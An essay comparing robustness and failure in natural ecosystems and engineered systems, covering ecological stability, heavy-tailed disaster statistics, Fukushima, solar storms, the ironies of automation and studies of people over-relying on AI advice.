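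*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) tested May's prediction that more complex ecosystems are less stable on 116 food webs from around the world. Webs with more species, more links or more varied interaction strengths were no less stable than others. Real webs had many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When Jacquet and colleagues replaced these with strengths drawn from a bell curve, the webs became less stable and May's pattern returned, with complexity explaining 64 per cent of the differences in stability.

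Theory and data conflict on the effect of weak interactions. Allesina Lab's *Stability criteria in Nature* reports a proof that predator–prey networks are less likely to be stable when a large majority of their interactions are weak. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that size explains the conflict, because the mathematics applies to very large networks and their food webs had 6 to 54 species. They also had no data on how strongly each species regulates itself, so they compared how much self-regulation the webs would need to be stable. Their result shows that complexity does not make real food webs less stable in the way May's formula predicts, but it does not show that those webs are stable.

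### Abrupt change in ecosystems

May's formula covers only small disturbances. After a larger one, an ecosystem may settle into a different state, a change ecologists call a regime shift. In a shallow lake, fertiliser from nearby farms may have little visible effect for years. Then algae cloud the water and the plants on the lake bed die for lack of light. Without their roots to hold it down, mud washes up and clouds the water further. Reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level is often not enough to clear the lake.

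In *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*, Abreu, Andersen Woltz and colleagues (2020) produced alternative states in the laboratory with two species of bacteria. They regularly diluted the mixture, and one species won when the dilution was weak and the other when it was strong. When they alternated between weak and strong dilution, either species could win, depending on how common it was at the start. Two ecosystems in identical surroundings could therefore end up different because of their history.

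An ecosystem can also be stable by May's definition but easy to disrupt. *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* reports experiments in which researchers added new species to communities of bacteria. Communities with weak interactions were steady, but newcomers established themselves in 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent when interactions were strong. Starting the weakly interacting communities with 12 species instead of 20 raised the figure to 85 per cent. So stronger interactions and more species made these communities harder to invade, although both make a random ecosystem less stable by May's definition.

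The lake's regime shift is a failure for the people who swim or fish there and for the species that needed the plants, though not necessarily in the engineering sense, since nobody built the lake to be clear.

### The survivorship problem

More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, by the usual estimate. Living species give a misleading picture of how robust natural systems tend to be, because we mostly see the systems that lasted.

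If 500 natural systems each have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year and another 500 each have a 0.1 per cent chance, about 478 of the 1,000 will remain after 50 years, all but two or three of them from the sturdier group. The average risk among the survivors will be about 0.15 per cent a year, compared with about 5 per cent for the original 1,000, although no individual system will have become safer. Someone who saw only the survivors might conclude that natural systems are generally very reliable, even though half of the original ones were fragile.

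The survivors in this example really are robust, since systems that have lasted a long time tend to be good at withstanding the disturbances of that period. But their survival doesn't show that arising without a designer makes a system robust. Comparing a forest that is thousands of years old with last year's software is therefore biased against the software. A better method would be to compare the forest with technologies that have also had a long time to fail, such as stone bridges, or to count the failures among both natural and engineered systems.

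Survivorship may also help reconcile May's result with the food webs. If most random ecosystems are unstable, the ones that have lasted long enough for us to study will be the unusual, stable ones. *Disorder-promoted stability* (2026) suggests that evolution had stable ecosystems to select from, since adding disorder can make some large model ecosystems more stable. But selection may not be the whole explanation. Jacquet and colleagues think many weak interactions arise simply because the consumers that join a food web later have broader diets.

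Even a long record covers only disturbances that have already happened. The American chestnut was one of the most common trees in the eastern United States when an Asian fungus arrived around 1900. The fungus killed billions of chestnuts within about fifty years, because the species had no effective defence against a disease it had never met.

### Does robustness always come with fragility?

The philosopher Thomas Nickles argues in *Dynamic Robustness and Design in Nature and Artifact* (2012) that robustness and fragility are closely linked in both nature and technology. In his view, complex robustness moves fragility elsewhere and can even create it where none existed. Cancer is a good example, because the cell division that lets an animal replace lost cells also allows tumours to form. An adult roundworm's body cells no longer divide, so they hardly ever form tumours, but the worm can't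 replace the cells it loses.

But the total amount of fragility can change when fragility moves. Flying became much safer while aircraft became more complex, and no new danger to passengers has cancelled out that gain. Nickles's claim is a good reason to look for the side effects of a safeguard, but we can't use it to predict how large they will be.

*The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, 2009) proposes that as a system develops, its parts become more closely related and new patterns of behaviour appear that involve many parts at once. Modules lose their independence, so a disturbance can travel by routes that nobody can find by studying the modules separately. Crutchfield thinks this happens in natural systems as well as engineered ones.

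His evidence from engineering and finance is better than his evidence from nature. He discusses stock market crashes, air travel and power grids, but his main natural examples are climate change, which human activity causes, and the loss of forests to insects, which human activity may contribute to. He also concedes that more structure leads to more fragility only under certain technical conditions. *E. coli* is evidence against a general version of the claim, because its control network still has fairly separate modules after billions of years of evolution.

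In *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, the biologist Olivier Hamant (2024) distinguishes living things from most technology and argues that plants are robust because they are inefficient. Their internal processes are often slow, random and redundant, and photosynthesis captures less than 2 per cent of the energy in sunlight. In his view, high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency, and people who want to imitate nature should stop optimising.

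The photosynthesis figure doesn't show much, because sunlight often isn't what limits a plant's growth. A plant short of water or nitrogen may waste light but use the scarce resource efficiently. Organisms also seem to economise on repair, if the evolutionary explanation of ageing is right. A large gain in robustness can sometimes require only a small loss of performance, as Newman and colleagues found with their forest model. Hamant is more convincing when he says that variation and spare parts look wasteful until conditions change.

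### Which differences remain

Self-repair separates organisms from machines less clearly if we count the people who run the machines, since a power grid with its repair crews also fixes itself. But a cut heals whether or not anyone understands how, while a crew usually has to find out what is wrong first, which took days after the FAA's ground stop.

Both machines and living systems can have degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, but it is more common in living systems. Engineers add it when they back up a generator with batteries, for example, but they have to decide where it is worth having. In cells, overlapping functions occur almost everywhere.

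Natural selection has also involved far more trials than any engineering programme, with losses that engineers couldn't accept. A bacterial population can lose most of its members to an antibiotic and recover from a few resistant survivors, but an airline can't let most of its aircraft crash in order to improve them. The bacterial population is robust because its members are expendable, so its robustness does little to protect any individual bacterium.

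Engineers have an advantage because they can plan ahead. After a crash, they can change every aircraft of the same type, including those that have never had a problem, while a useful mutation spreads only through the descendants of the organism that had it. They can also test a design against conditions that have not yet occurred, such as a higher flood or a heavier load, whereas chestnut trees could not prepare for the fungus before it arrived.

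## How do technological accidents compare with natural hazards?

An engineer deciding how large a flood to prepare for needs to know how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger. The same applies to earthquakes, fires, blackouts and reactor accidents.

Researchers often describe the sizes of such events with a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x falls as x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. When α is 1 or less and sizes have no upper limit, the average size is infinite. Real events do have a limit, but the largest one can still make up much of the total. (Researchers who work with the probability density quote an exponent larger by 1, so a published 1.67 and a published 0.67 can describe the same earthquakes.)

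### Earthquakes

The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the yearly number of earthquakes, N, with a magnitude of at least M:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so each one-unit increase in magnitude cuts the number of earthquakes about tenfold. Worldwide averages in the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Facts and Statistics* follow this pattern: 1,319 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 5 and 5.9, 134 between 6 and 6.9, 15 between 7 and 7.9, and one of magnitude 8 or more.

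Each step in magnitude also means about 32 times (10^1.5) as much energy, so α for energy is b/1.5, or two thirds when b is 1. *Earthquake Dynamics as a Benchmark for Scale-Invariant Behavior* (Duplat, Varas and Ramos, 2025) reports almost exactly this value for both Japan and southern California. The 2011 Tōhoku earthquake released more than 63 per cent of all the energy in forty years of Japanese records.

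Small differences in the exponent greatly change how often large earthquakes are expected. Duplat and colleagues kept the total number of Japanese earthquakes fixed and changed only α. With the real value, an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more happens about every 6.6 years. With an α of 0.9 it would happen every 3,600 years, and with 0.5 every 24 days. Li, Wang and Sornette (2025), in *Unifying the Gutenberg-Richter Law with Probabilistic Catalog Completeness*, found that b also varies systematically by region and tectonic setting. Out of 1,000 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5, we should expect one to reach magnitude 8 if b is 1, and four if b is 0.8.

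The law must also stop holding at the largest magnitudes, because faults have a limited size. *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) compared six models and found that the best one tapers off gradually there. Adding a separate class of extreme earthquakes did not improve that model.

### Fires, blackouts and reactors

Records of other events are often much sparser. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) fits power laws to 24 data sets, including wildfires and blackouts in the United States. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) uses 22 years of official blackout reports. For nuclear power, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collects 174 accidents that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and estimates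 the cost of each, counting every death as $6 million.

A power law usually describes only the larger events, so the table also gives the number of events in that part of each record.

| Events and how their size is measured | Events in the record | Events in the tail | α | Events ten times as large are rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes in California, by strength of shaking (Clauset and colleagues) | 19,302 | 11,697 | 0.64 | 4.4 |
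| Wildfires on US federal land, by area (Clauset and colleagues) | 203,785 | 521 | 1.2 | 16 |
| US blackouts, by customers affected (Clauset and colleagues) | 211 | 59 | 1.3 | 20 |
| North American blackouts, by customers affected (Carreras and colleagues) | 467 | 252 | 0.82 | 6.6 |
| North American blackouts, by power lost (Carreras and colleagues) | 512 | 123 | 1.16 | 14 |
| Nuclear accidents since 1980, by cost (Wheatley and colleagues) | 174 since 1946 | 59 | 0.55 | 3.5 |

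Nuclear accidents have the heaviest tail, earthquakes are close behind, and wildfires have a much thinner one, so these figures do not divide neatly into natural and technological. The comparison is also rough because α depends on what is measured. If the damage from an earthquake grew as the square of its energy, α for damage would be half of α for energy.

When event sizes have heavy tails, rare large events can deserve more attention than common smaller ones. Carreras and colleagues compared medium blackouts in western North America, which cut off 100 to 1,000 megawatts, with larger ones. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to the power lost, the large ones account for nearly three times as much expected cost as the medium ones. If cost rises faster than that because large blackouts last longer, they account for nearly twelve times as much. The average blackout size in a single year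 is almost useless as a measure of reliability, because it has only about a 15 per cent chance of falling within a third of the true figure. Even a ten-year average has only slightly more than an even chance.

Heavy-tailed losses do not necessarily add up to a large total. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the damage in Wheatley and colleagues' record, but coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

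### Why many claimed power laws are weakly supported

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so researchers have often fitted a line to such a graph and concluded that their data followed a power law. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 numbers generated from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. Lines fitted to the histogram gave exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5, while a better statistical method gave 2.50.

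A good straight line is also weak evidence that the data follow a power law. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, can look almost straight over a wide range. Its tail eventually falls off faster, so both distributions can fit the recorded events well but imply very different sizes for the worst future event.

Clauset and colleagues first asked whether a power law was a plausible fit to each of their 24 data sets, then whether other distributions fitted equally well. They ruled out a pure power law for seven data sets, including those on earthquakes and wildfires. They rated the support for a power law "good" in only one of the remaining 17, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

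The test is easier to pass with little data. The blackout data passed with 59 events in the tail, while the earthquake data failed with 11,697. The blackout data were too sparse to rule out even an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. The case for heavy-tailed blackouts rests more on repeated findings, and *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) lists similar reports from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. But some of those reports may share the same statistical weakness. *The Many Faces of Resilience*, for instance, supports an α of 0.953 for outages in the western United States by how closely a line fits the data. That value may well be right, since it is close to the 0.98 that Carreras and colleagues found for the western grid with a better method, but the close fit is not good evidence for it.

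The earthquake data probably failed the power-law test because of the taper at large magnitudes, since a power law with a cut-off fitted much better. Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, used different earthquake data and found that a power law did describe California earthquakes, while worldwide earthquakes needed two power laws joined together. The case for a power law is weaker for wildfires. Corral and González found that a log-normal distribution usually described them better. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) examined an Italian record and found a power law acceptable only for the largest 51 fires, which covered less than a tenfold range of sizes.

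The two estimates of α for blackouts, with size measured by customers affected, show how much the result can depend on the analysis. Both use data from the same official reporting system and overlapping years, but one analysis fitted blackouts above 90,000 customers and the other only those above 230,000. With an α of 0.82, a blackout a hundred times as large is 44 times as rare, while with an α of 1.3 it is 400 times as rare. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) say in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* that modern methods clearly indicate an α above 1, but the lower estimate also came from modern methods.

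The largest blackouts may not follow the same curve as the rest. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reviews simulations in which some grids produced a smooth range of blackout sizes and others only very small or very large ones. Planners still need some estimate of blackouts larger than any on record. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) extends the observed trend to larger blackouts, on the reasonable ground that the largest possible one has probably not happened yet.

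### How much a record shows in advance

Seismologists have the advantage that tectonic plates move at nearly the same speed from one century to the next, so earthquakes in 1920 are still informative about the 2030s. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Number of Magnitude 7.0 and Greater Earthquakes per Year* counts 2,061 such earthquakes between 1900 and 2005, an average of 19.4 a year. Later revisions to the magnitudes have lowered that average, and single years vary widely, with 39 in 1950 and 6 in 1986. Past floods and wildfires are a less reliable guide to future ones because the climate is changing. Even for earthquakes, a century of records is short compared with the time between the largest ones on a given stretch of coast.

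The nuclear record is shorter and less stable. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and then levelled off after Chernobyl, at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of these accidents fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. Part of the drop in the median may be due to operators starting to report more small accidents.

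By 1980 there had been 44 costly accidents, and their costs followed an exponential curve. A forecaster who extended that curve could have done the statistics correctly and still been badly wrong, because they would have given an accident as expensive as Fukushima, which cost roughly $166 billion, a practically zero chance of happening.

Some nuclear experts argue that such statistics are hopeless because engineers change the reactors after every serious accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers successfully price risks for people and companies that also learn from their mistakes. This is a fair answer for car insurance, where millions of small claims soon reveal a change in risk, but it is less convincing for reactors, where one accident can outweigh all the others and decades may pass before the next.

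Wheatley and colleagues' forecasts deserve similar caution. They estimate a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but acknowledge "tremendous" uncertainty. A University of Sussex summary of their later work expects accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima once or twice a century. They also argue that the four largest releases of radiation are "dragon-kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the rest, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable past a certain point. That is physically plausible, but the statistical test used only 15 events.

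### What humanity's survival shows

For the most extreme outcome, human extinction, nobody can count past cases. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall found a way to limit the natural risk anyway in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If the chance of extinction from natural causes is μ each year, the chance of surviving T years is:

(1 − μ)^T

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000, our species would have had only a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long. If the risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than 1 in a million. The true annual risk is therefore very probably below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. These limits cover asteroids, supervolcanoes and any natural danger that nobody has thought of, provided that our ancestors faced it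 too.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several forms of this bias and found that it was unlikely to change the bounds much. The bounds are also consistent with how long other mammal species have typically lasted.

The same formula gives much less reassuring results for anything recent. The table shows the results for nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years, and for a hypothetical technology introduced five years ago.

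| Length of record | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 81 years (nuclear weapons) | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 years (a new technology) | 37% | 94% |

Surviving 81 years with nuclear weapons cannot rule out a yearly extinction risk much smaller than 1 in 36, though it does not show that the risk is near that figure. People therefore have to judge the risk by other evidence, such as how the weapons work and how armies control them. Estimating risk from years survived also assumes that the risk is constant, but the risk from a new technology can rise as it becomes more powerful or widespread. Even some natural risks may have changed, since a new virus can now cross an ocean in a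 day.

### Disasters that are only partly natural

All these comparisons assume that we can tell natural hazards from technological ones. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner questioned this in *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters* (1976). They observed that disasters had become more frequent and deadlier over the previous fifty years, mostly in poor countries, although there was no evidence that the Earth's geology or climate had become more violent. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, and that planners should treat vulnerability as the real cause of disaster.

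In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people. The next month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed around 500 people. Much of the difference was due to buildings, since Chile had strict building codes and Haiti had almost none, but Haiti's earthquake was also shallow and close to the capital.

Blackouts are technological accidents, but nature often helps to cause them. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) examined 427 North American blackouts and found that weather had played a part in about half. Leaving those out made no noticeable difference to the distribution of sizes. The weather apparently helped to determine when a blackout started, while the grid determined how far it spread. Weron and Simonsen,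 in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, report that about 30 per cent of blackouts fall in July and August, which shows nature's influence on their timing. Nesti and colleagues propose that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do, rather than because of the weather or the grid. A blackout that cuts off a region affects about as many people as live in its largest city.

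### Fukushima

The Tōhoku earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically, and when the earthquake cut the outside power supply, emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. The owner, TEPCO, had planned for waves of about 6 metres, and most of the generators and much of the switchgear were in basements. The flood knocked out almost all power, so the operators could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores melted.

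The largest accident in Wheatley and colleagues' nuclear record began with an earthquake that was the largest in the Japanese earthquake record. The accident can be called natural or technological, depending on which step one looks at. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people, nearly all of them away from the plant. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. The evacuation and its hardships contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mainly among the old and sick.

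The evidence for a human cause is strong. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake and met a tsunami of similar height, but its builders had placed it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that waves of more than 15 metres were possible at Fukushima, but the company had not acted on the result. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident "man-made".

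Fukushima may also be typical of current nuclear risk. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, estimate that "exogenous factors", presumably events outside the plant such as floods and earthquakes, account for 95 per cent of that risk. They calculate that designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents of Fukushima's size to about one every 300 years across all the world's reactors.

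### Solar storms

Engineering made an old danger worse at Fukushima, but it created nearly all of the danger from solar storms. The Sun sometimes throws out clouds of charged particles that disturb the Earth's magnetic field. For most of history, the only effect people on the ground noticed was the aurora. In 1859 the strongest storm on record, the Carrington event, gave telegraph operators electric shocks and set fire to some of their equipment.

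Power grids are more exposed than telegraphs. The changing magnetic field drives currents through long transmission lines, which disrupt transformers and disturb the voltage. In March 1989, a storm weaker than the Carrington event of 1859 caused protective equipment in Quebec to disconnect seven devices that steadied the voltage. The grid collapsed within about 90 seconds, leaving six million people without electricity for around nine hours. The added danger since 1859 came from Quebec's long power lines, not from a change in the Sun. The lines ran over rock that conducts electricity poorly, which forces more of the current into them.

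Grids can also become less vulnerable. In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in about twenty years disrupted satellite guidance for tractors but caused no major blackout. Nobody knows how modern grids would cope with another Carrington event, or how likely one is. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley extended a power law from smaller storms and estimated a 12 per cent chance within ten years. In 2019 David Moriña and colleagues used a different statistical model and estimated the chance at between 0.46 and 1.88 per cent. The estimates differ by a factor of six or more, largely because of different assumptions about how quickly storms become rarer as they get stronger. A grid operator deciding whether to buy spare transformers has to choose between them.

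### Why natural hazards kill fewer people

O'Keefe and colleagues were right that vulnerability matters, but the trend they described has since reversed. According to EM-DAT, an international disaster database, natural hazards killed about half a million people a year in the 1920s. Between 2004 and 2023 they killed about 65,000 a year, although the world's population had more than tripled. They killed over 86,000 people in 2023, more than 50,000 of them in one earthquake in Turkey and Syria, and 16,753 in 2024.

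Engineering is not the only reason deaths have fallen since the 1920s. Famines following drought caused many of the deaths in that decade, and war and government policy made those famines worse. A better measure is the death rate among people exposed to a hazard. Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen calculated this rate for floods, storms, droughts and other climate-related hazards in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (2019). They found that it fell by a factor of 6.5 between the 1980s and the decade ending in 2016.

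A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of comparable strength, killed about 4,000 in 2007. By then Bangladesh had forecasts, thousands of volunteers to spread warnings, and many more concrete shelters.

The Roots of Progress' *How to tame a complex system* draws a general argument from successes like this. We can't control the weather, and we can predict it only a few days ahead, but irrigation, sturdy buildings and early warnings protect us from many of its effects. Likewise, doctors don't need to know which germs will land on a scalpel, because enough heat kills all of them. In this view, we can manage a system without predicting it exactly, as long as we know how much it varies. For example, we can't say when the next flood will come, but we can work out how high a hundred-year flood would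 be and build levees higher than that.

The argument works well for scalpels and reasonably well for rivers with long records. It is weaker when the largest events cause most of the total harm and the record is too short to include them. TEPCO built for a range of waves, but the range was too low. Geologists already knew from sand left inland by a tsunami in 869 that the sea could reach much further than the modern record suggested.

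Protection has also made less difference to deaths from earthquakes, which give seconds of warning at best. The Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami killed about 230,000 people in December 2004, and Haiti's earthquake followed in January 2010. Engineers know how to build houses that survive most earthquakes, but many people in earthquake-prone areas still live in weaker ones.

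## Why do people come to rely too much on designed systems?

People usually start relying on a system because it works. As years pass without a failure, it seems safer, and the skills, spare equipment and habits that people would need to manage without it start to look like a waste of money. If they let these go, the next failure does more harm. The expected harm per year is roughly:

failures expected per year × harm from each failure

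A good record is evidence about only the first of these numbers, and it is often weak evidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The probability of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were, so the record did little to show which estimate was correct.

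### Trust and reliance

Psychologists distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because one can change without the other. Someone may distrust a lift but take it every day because they can't climb the stairs, or trust a navigation app but ignore it because they know the road. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, which nearly merges the two.

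Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, use "trust miscalibration" to mean relying on a system more or less than its capabilities warrant. This definition describes reliance rather than trust. People with no alternative rely on a system whether or not they trust it, so a survey of trust can't show overreliance by itself.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate plants because operators make mistakes, but leave the operators with the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

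People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. Manual skills fade without use, but operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the plants of her day depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

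Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than one should. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with volunteers who did two manual tasks on a flight simulator while an automatic monitor checked for engine faults and sometimes missed one. The volunteers noticed about a third of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers without the manual tasks noticed nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to come partly from how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey reached the same conclusion.

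Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Disuse often follows false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99 per cent of real emergencies and goes off wrongly in 1 per cent of normal situations. If 1 situation in 1,000 is an emergency, only about 1 alarm in 11 is real. Operators who learn to ignore this alarm are judging it by its past performance, as complacent operators do with the systems they trust too much.

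### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers had intended, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded dozens of times, but the crew did not lower the nose for long enough to recover. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

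French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, since the autopilot normally did that flying and the pilots had to take over at the hardest moment.

Lack of practice is only part of the explanation. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed wrong. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way at least a dozen times and kept control. Air France began replacing the speed sensors only days before the crash, perhaps because those successes had made the fault look manageable.

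### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

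The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

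The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended a screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found.

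Another of the study's results raises doubts. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before the software was introduced. Either the doctors had become so much less careful that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although advanced growths may be easier to see.

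A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before that period and 30.0 per cent after it. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is precise enough that a lasting drop as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, though the two studies measured different kinds of growth.

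Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the effect may disappear some time after the AI is removed. If so, the effect is more like complacency than lost skill. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors lost nothing because they never relied on the software, which made no clear difference to how much they found.

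*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which an organisation gives a tool to its teams in random order and regularly measures how well they work without it. This would help separate lost skill from changes in patients or effort.

### Experiments on relying on AI

Experiments can show more directly whether people follow wrong AI advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then had them discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

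When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which chatbot to believe. They followed the helpful chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 per cent. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

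So a system that seems to have run for a long time without failing may have failed without anyone noticing. The experiment probably exaggerates this problem for familiar subjects, because its questions were very hard. People in an earlier test got only 47 per cent of them right, about the same as guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against.

Professionals resist bad advice better than non-experts, but it still misleads them. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice cut accuracy from 51 to 34 per cent among non-experts judging art, and from 51 to 44 per cent among professionals in a dermatology task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of the cells in a sample. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments,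 correcting a mistake in 29 and introducing one in 38. Time pressure did not make these new errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

Other experiments tested how people perform after an AI assistant is taken away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that knew the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had it.

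That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass this test with an AI's help. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, fixed the flaw, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less. Nobody was paid for correct answers either, so the results may reflect effort more than ability.

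Longer studies have found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz, without finishing their task significantly faster. In another study, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The design of the tool seems to matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help made students perform worse when they later worked without it, while an AI tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm.

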